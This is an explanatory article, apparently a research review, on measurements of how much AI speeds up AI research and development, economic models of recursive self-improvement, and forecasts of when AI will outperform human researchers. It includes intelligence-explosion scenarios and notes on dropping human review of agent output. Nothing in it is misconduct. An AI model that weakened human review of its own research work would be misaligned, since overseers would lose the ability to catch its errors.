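- On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier.
- In a recurring test, a new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

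The second figure comes closest to measuring reliability, since it counts how often the model succeeds at work without a clear specification. The model still fails to complete about one in four of these tasks. The third figure measures capability on a task with an automatic score, which lets a model try many versions and keep the fastest.

Kwa (2026) uses several standard economic models to estimate the gain in research from the gain in code. In all of them, eight times as much code implies that researchers' output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, but if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, most of the added code is unnecessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

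Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work Claude controls, as well as how much it produces. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a very fast rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. If the models were too generous about what counts as leading, the share would be inflated. The figure doesn't measure how good the resulting research was or how much time the supervisors saved.

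OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much AI its researchers use. In November, the company released a second report with the same title. The table gives the daily value of the AI agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Heavy user (90th percentile) | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

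By October, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, though the researchers don't pay for them. Hours spent on dead ends count toward the total as much as hours spent solving problems.

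Other changes at OpenAI suggest real benefits. Each researcher now runs more experiments, and researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often. One team stopped holding its help sessions. The company notes that it also has far more computing power than in 2025, which would increase the number of experiments even without agents.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in AI self-improvement in November 2026. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it helps researchers as much as a highly capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with what the same researchers had in 2024. Because the threshold is for assistance, a model can reach it without being able to run a research project.

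In an internal survey with almost the same question, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This preference doesn't measure output. People might prefer an agent to a colleague whose work is better, because the agent is available at any hour and can run in sixteen copies at once.

In another survey, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that values 60% of its people with agents as much as all of them without agents is in effect estimating that agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This assumes that output is proportional to headcount. The factor is smaller if the last people to join a team add less than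 the average.

The question is hypothetical, but a trade makes people think about what they would lose, unlike a request for a speed multiple. The answer is also close to the factor of 1.7 implied by METR's estimates for Anthropic, although the two figures come from different companies and measure different things.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named and said models had helped carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the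 ideas they named for both models.

These are a few people's recollections, and people may tend to remember an idea as their own. Still, the difference between the two models could be an early sign of a shift, because it appeared in the same team within a few months. One interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

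In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these numbers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into the estimates and a speedup for individuals is not the same as a speedup for the company, as Infobae explains.

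People can sincerely report a number like 12 and still mislead, because they tend to think of the tasks where the tool helps most. Suppose coding takes up 60% of someone's time, and AI makes it 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The whole job then takes 45% as long as before, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls this very unlikely.

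More formal surveys also have problems. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

That research includes the best-known trial of AI and programming, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on mature open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

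| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. They believed AI had sped them up even though they had just done the work themselves. The size of the slowdown is out of date because the models are from early 2025, and the setting favoured people who knew their code well. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant because it concerns people's perception, not a particular model.

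The trial shows only that self-reports can be badly wrong, not that they are all too high by the same amount. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the trial's factor of about 1.5, correcting their estimate of 12 would still give 8. METR's comparison with AECI is a better reason to doubt that estimate.

### How the trial design broke down

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), it announced that the new data gave an unreliable signal. Developers had become so used to AI that some refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Others left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

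This kind of selection hides the largest benefits. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and makes no difference to the rest. If each task takes an hour without AI, two tasks, one of each kind, take 80 minutes with it instead of 120, a speedup of 1.5. If the developer submits only tasks of the second kind to the trial, the researchers will find no speedup.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than in its raw data. In its progress report (METR, 2026), it says newer models seem to speed developers up meaningfully, unlike those of early 2025. It plans to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay so that developers will agree to work without AI. It will also study records of how people use AI.

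As AI tools improve, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them. Randomized trials, the most rigorous way to measure AI's effect on productivity, therefore stopped working just as the effect seems to have become large. Usage records can cover many more people, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other differences between heavy users and other people.

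### Where people still have to step in

OpenAI's researchers use the company's agents for real work, so the agents' success rates there are some of the most useful evidence on reliability outside benchmarks. The November report estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
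|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at both lengths at least doubled in seven months, but the success rate is lower than benchmarks would suggest. On METR's curve, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about three hours, while OpenAI's agents, which had newer models available by October, finished fewer than half of such tasks unaided. The two measurements come from different companies and use different tasks. But a lower rate on real requests is not surprising, because they are often vague, depend on knowledge of the company's systems, and have to produce results that satisfy a colleague.

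Success also falls more slowly with length than the half-life model predicts. In October, the success rate on the shorter tasks was 46%, from which the model predicts 21% on tasks twice as long, but the measured rate was 35%. As in METR's data, differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could explain this.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give these success rates:

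| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring, answering questions and summarising, and worst at building things that other work will depend on. They build training and testing environments without help only 29% of the time. These environments are particularly important for self-improvement because they provide the external checks that reinforcement learning needs.

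The differences also make the trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose they first gave agents four serving-code tasks for every monitoring task, and later gave them equal numbers of both. At the rates in the table, average success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents had not improved at either. If researchers instead gave agents harder work as they improved, the average could understate the improvement.

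Another complication is that AI does the grading. For its September report, OpenAI had an agent classify the outcome of each task, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If such a classifier marked one in ten failures as successes and made no other errors, a true success rate of 40% would appear as 46%. Excluding uncertain cases probably also skews the sample towards work that is easy to check.

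According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. An intervention can be anything from a short clarification to a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much time people spent helping. Only the successes without help are evidence that an agent can do the job alone.

Assignments that look complete can still contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", which someone has to review closely before the company uses large amounts of computing power on it.

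METR (2025) saw the same problem when it gave an AI agent a few of the tasks from its programming trial. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The models are old, but the later study of SWE-bench Verified showed that the difference between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer has persisted.

Open-ended research is even harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's experience that agents can do much of the work while people judge its value.

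A similar difference appears in everyday software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Some of the extra activity may have gone into better quality or into projects that were not yet ready. But the figures are also consistent with writing code being only one of several limits on releases, and with testing, review and decisions about what to build speeding up less.

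Review time can be a severe limit when an agent is unreliable. Suppose a person checks everything the agent produces, finds every failure and redoes the failed tasks by hand. If s is the agent's success rate and c is the time a review takes, as a share of the time the task would take by hand, then

speedup = 1 / (c + 1 − s).

| Agent's success rate | Review takes 25% of the task | Review takes 10% of the task |
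|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 9.1 |

At a 46% success rate, close to the rate for OpenAI's shorter tasks, the agent saves little time even if review is quick. Raising the rate to 80% helps a great deal. Above 95%, faster review matters more than further gains in the success rate. If review takes a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, even a perfect agent can't make the work more than four times faster.

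A trustworthy self-check would reduce c, because people could review only the outputs the agent flagged as uncertain. An unreliable one would save review time only by letting errors through. If people stop reviewing an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, they accept one wrong result in twenty, and in research a wrong result can send weeks of later experiments in the wrong direction.

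## Economic models of AI speeding up AI research

Economists treat AI research as a production process that turns research labour and computing power into better algorithms. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models add to the research labour. Economists use this framework to examine why doubling the speed of researchers may not double the pace of progress, and why a faster pace this year may not lead to a still faster one next year.

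Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in a series of economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to train an AI model to a given level of capability. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute.

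### The feedback condition

Each link in the loop has a strength, which economists call an elasticity. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Call the amount of efficiency that researchers add each month the rate of discovery. The basic loop has three links:

- a is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of discovery, with the same researchers and the same help from AI.
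- b is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

The loop accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

For progress to accelerate with no extra people or compute, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has to raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%. The threshold is 1% because the pace of progress is measured as a percentage. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, a further 10% improvement is twice as large in absolute terms, so the rate of discovery has to double to keep the pace steady.

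Ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy improvements first, and this keeps *a* low. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady growth has taken more and more research. Suppose *a* is 0.4 in AI. The table shows how the pace would change by the time algorithms were ten times as efficient, if nobody added people or compute.

| Contribution of AI (b × c) | Total | Pace compared with the start |
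|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In the second row, research still slows down even though AI helps a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automating research isn't enough for an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines.

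An intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, is harder still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that it requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose the research for one generation of models takes ten months, and each generation halves the research time for the next. Any number of generations would then fit into 20 months. If each one also needs a two-month training run, ten generations would take about 40 months. Progress would still be extremely fast, but it could never exceed one generation every two months.

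### From faster coding to faster research

The strength of the loop depends on how much AI helps researchers, and the most striking public figure for that is the eightfold rise in code output per person at Anthropic. Kwa used it to estimate the uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, a standard economic model gives

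uplift = M^β.

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI lets them write eight times as much code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then be as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything. The uplift is less than eight because the calculation assumes AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

The share of time spent coding is a guess, based on what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if that share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. The other assumptions affect the uplift less.

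| Assumption about code and other work | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.83 |
| Code replaces other work more easily or less easily | 2.75 to 2.91 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 |

The second range is narrow because researchers can shift their time between coding and other work, which has two effects that roughly cancel. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they will spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI has made each hour of coding far more productive and freed a lot of time. If code easily replaces other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

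In the extreme case, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only half of researchers' time, so useful code could at most double. Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code as evidence against this case, but the rise could also mean that researchers are producing a lot of code their research doesn't need.

He gives three reasons why code output may overstate useful output:

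- *AI writes longer code.* In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.
- *Cheap code is often barely useful.* People now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project.
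- *People don't allocate their time perfectly.* Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research justifies.

The effects of these reasons multiply, so if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, the eightfold rise becomes 2.7-fold and the uplift becomes 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He also notes that the uplift could be higher, because a modest 1.3-fold speedup of the other work would raise it from 2.8 to 3.2.

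### From uplift to the pace of progress

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A team that comes up with ideas twice as fast can't test twice as many on the same chips.

Redwood Research proposes a simple formula for this. Algorithmic progress speeds up with the uplift to the power 0.55 and experimental compute to the power 0.45. About two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. If compute keeps growing as before,

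change in pace = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3.

An uplift of 4 makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's figure, an uplift of 2.8, would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers would need an uplift of 5.3 to double the overall pace.

The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

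| Exponent on labour | Pace with an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 40, about ten times the 4 that its staff reported. That implies an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula. Redwood Research thinks 40 is far too high, and the AI Futures Project's model implies that an uplift of around 8 would be enough. Research on how far labour can replace experimental compute is still inconclusive, so an uplift figure alone is weak evidence of the pace.

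Estimates of uplift also depend on whether it means faster employees or more of them. Making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many, because extra people have to divide up the work and wait for one another. Surveys that ask about "productivity" often don't specify which they mean. Redwood Research used the stricter meaning, faster employees, and its guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was only about 1.55 times.

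### Whether the feedback is strong enough

To compare the feedback condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI agents and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. The condition becomes

return to research × rise in effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

1. *The return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1.
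2. *Index points per unit of efficiency* is 6.5. Epoch's index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. *The rise in effort per index point* is almost unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made research 15% more productive. The paper estimates the actual effect from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI. Later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the uplift would have been around tenfold. Cunningham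 and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, even using the fourfold figure, which they think is probably too high.

The 9% rate is an average, so the gap between it and the threshold is smaller than it looks. Early models hardly helped with research, so most of the uplift probably came from later ones. If all of it came in the last eight points, the rate over those points was 19%, which is above the threshold.

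The other inputs are uncertain too. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. This would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even the average would pass. But combined with the growth in training compute, it would also imply that Epoch's index rises by about 25 points a year, while Epoch measures 14. The return could also be lower, and the threshold higher, if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

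The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate that less than a doubling would be enough. Much of this difference could come from different assumptions about uplift. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to a total uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, a range that includes Redwood Research's guess of 1.55.

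Part of Naam's argument for a weak loop is that AI models are unreliable at research. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models needed no help to complete 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon on this work was only about 15 minutes, compared with the three hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks. Research that takes months requires long chains of such tasks. If a model completes each task without help 86% of the time, it completes ten in a row 22% of the time. OpenAI's agents had improved by October, but they still often needed help.

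Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but add less and less on the hardest ones, which would limit how far companies could make up for weak agents by running more of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that also suggests diminishing returns. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

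The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years because they could practise on questions whose answers a program can check. If so, diminishing returns in 2026 would be weak evidence about 2028. How well the comparison holds depends on how much of AI research a program can check in this way.

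METR found in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This weakens one part of Naam's case, that he had seen no sign of progress speeding up, though it applies only to one company and to well-specified tasks. The finding doesn't refute his argument about diminishing returns, which concerns what happens after a speedup.

The finding also makes the staff's uplift figure of 4 look less exaggerated than it did in the spring. If AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.7, Redwood Research's formula implies an uplift of about 3.7 on top of whatever help AI already gave in 2025. With the other two exponents, the uplift would be 2.8 or 11.

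But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. In the table's second row, where the total is 0.7, doubling research effort once would double the pace at first, but the pace would be back where it started by the time algorithms were ten times as efficient. A company can hide this decline by adding more compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster pace, but compute for experiments and compute for running agents are separate inputs to research.

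The length of the speedup is some evidence of a strong feedback loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough could have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. The evidence would be clearer if the pace kept rising after growth in people and compute had slowed.

### Review as a limit on the loop

All these models treat AI's contribution as useful work, but someone has to find out whether it is. If people must review every output, their time limits the loop. Suppose that before AI, review took a quarter of researchers' time and producing the work took the rest. If AI makes production g times as fast and review h times as fast, then

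uplift = 1 / (0.75/g + 0.25/h).

| Speed of production | Review at the old speed | Review twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Once production is four times as fast, doubling the speed of review helps more than doubling the speed of production again. If review stays at its old speed, the overall speedup can't exceed 4 times, however fast production gets. This is Kwa's case of fixed proportions, with review as the part that AI doesn't speed up.

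Slow review also weakens the feedback loop. Doubling production speed from 4x to 8x raises the uplift by 27%, but doubling it from 16x to 32x raises the uplift by only 9%. So as models get better at producing work, each further improvement adds less to research, and a loop that began above the threshold can fall below it.

A good self-check could remove much of this limit. If an agent is right 90% of the time, and its check accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, people who review only the rejected outputs look at 13.5% of the total. With production eight times as fast as before, this raises the uplift from 2.9 to 7.8, nearly twice the most that faster production could achieve with full review. These figures leave out the time it takes to repair rejected work.

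However, about 1.2% of the outputs nobody reviews are wrong, or 4.1% if the check can't detect 30% of the agent's errors. Later experiments build on those errors, so a company that stops reviewing because its agents seem reliable could raise its measured output while slowing its real progress.

Some parts of AI research have easy external checks. A timer shows whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing whether a new architecture is better may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, which could produce a spurt of progress that later stalls. If half of the compute for training goes into a process that AI can improve and half into one that it can't, even cutting the first half to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

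The improvements may also be uneven. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can write large numbers of maths problems and keep the ones whose answers prove correct, which gives the next model more material to learn from. AI can't produce training material this way for work that depends on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones keep improving at their old pace. Models could then become much better at optimising code without becoming reliable at work that no program can check.

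## Forecasts of when systems will outperform humans on many tasks

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters read the evidence differently and partly because they are predicting different things. For example, a system that writes better code than any engineer may still choose bad research projects, and one that matches experts at everything may cost too much to replace them.

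### What counts as outperforming people

The narrowest milestone is an 80% time horizon of a given length, such as a working month. It covers only the kinds of task that METR can score.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses three broader milestones:

- *Automated coder.* An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
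- *Superhuman AI researcher.* A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is the main milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).
- *Top-expert-dominating AI.* The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

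A company can pass the first two milestones while still depending heavily on people. Suppose its engineers produce 1 unit of work without AI, AI produces 2 units without engineers, and together they produce 20. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has an automated coder. But laying off the engineers would still cut its output by 90%.

Surveys use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. AI Impacts asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better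 and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus includes a physical task, assembling a complicated model car, in its question on general AI.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to grade that prediction.

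The table gives recent forecasts, including two by individuals: the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

| Forecasters and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much |
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same condition |
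| Mowshowitz, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, Apr–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| The institute's superforecasters, Apr–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, on the same condition |
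| AI Impacts survey, Dec 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, Dec 2024 | Automation of all occupations | 50% by 2098 |

The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Together, these answers imply overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

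The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, even though machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The survey's organizers don't know why the gap is so large. A question's wording can evidently affect a forecast as much as the respondent's view of AI does. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and people at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

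All these surveys predate METR's November report on Anthropic, as does a newer one described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The survey used a looser definition of AGI, requiring only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is small, but the answers show how much earlier the estimated date can be under such a definition.

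### From three hours to a working month

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working month has about 167 hours, so

number of doublings needed = log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75.

If the length of tasks that systems can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, this takes 23 months, until April 2028. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, it takes 40 months, until September 2029. Systems would then reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, in June 2029 at the faster rate or October 2031 at the slower one.

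The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and starting from either end moves the April 2028 date by only about four months.

These dates are earlier than many people expected until recently. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it would have to double about every three and a half months to reach one month by then. That is close to the doubling time of 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks, although those are a different set of tasks.

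The trend could also speed up. An agent that notices and repairs all its mistakes could work on a task of any length, so each doubling might take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 80% horizon would reach a month in November 2027, and agents could handle tasks of any length by September 2029.

Whether that will happen depends on what makes long tasks hard. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the common view that an agent able to plan and correct errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader objected that junior software developers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a large project for years. This is a good objection because long projects also require decisions about what to build. METR's tasks include few such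 decisions.

An agent that completes 80% of month-long tasks is still too unreliable for much work. It has a 33% chance of completing five in a row, and a failure can waste the month and any work that depends on it. In METR's tests, people succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time could already beat them on average. But employees who get stuck can usually say so and ask for help, while many failed AI attempts end without warning.

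The table shows when the horizon would reach one month at different success rates, starting from Mythos Preview.

| Success rate on one-month tasks | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (starting from 16 hours) | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% (starting from 3.1 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 99%, constant failure rate (starting from 15 minutes) | June 2029 | October 2031 |
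| 99%, METR's curve (starting from 3.5 minutes) | March 2030 | January 2033 |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizons, and the table assumes that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. Even so, requiring 99% success instead of 80% delays the milestone by at least a year, and by more than three years in the slowest case.

### The November update from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI agents speed up AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion that reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's researchers later came to expect slower progress. They revised their forecast again on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic.

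Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. The figure follows from METR's two main estimates, that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. They calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
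|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas and experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
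| The group's full model, using only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

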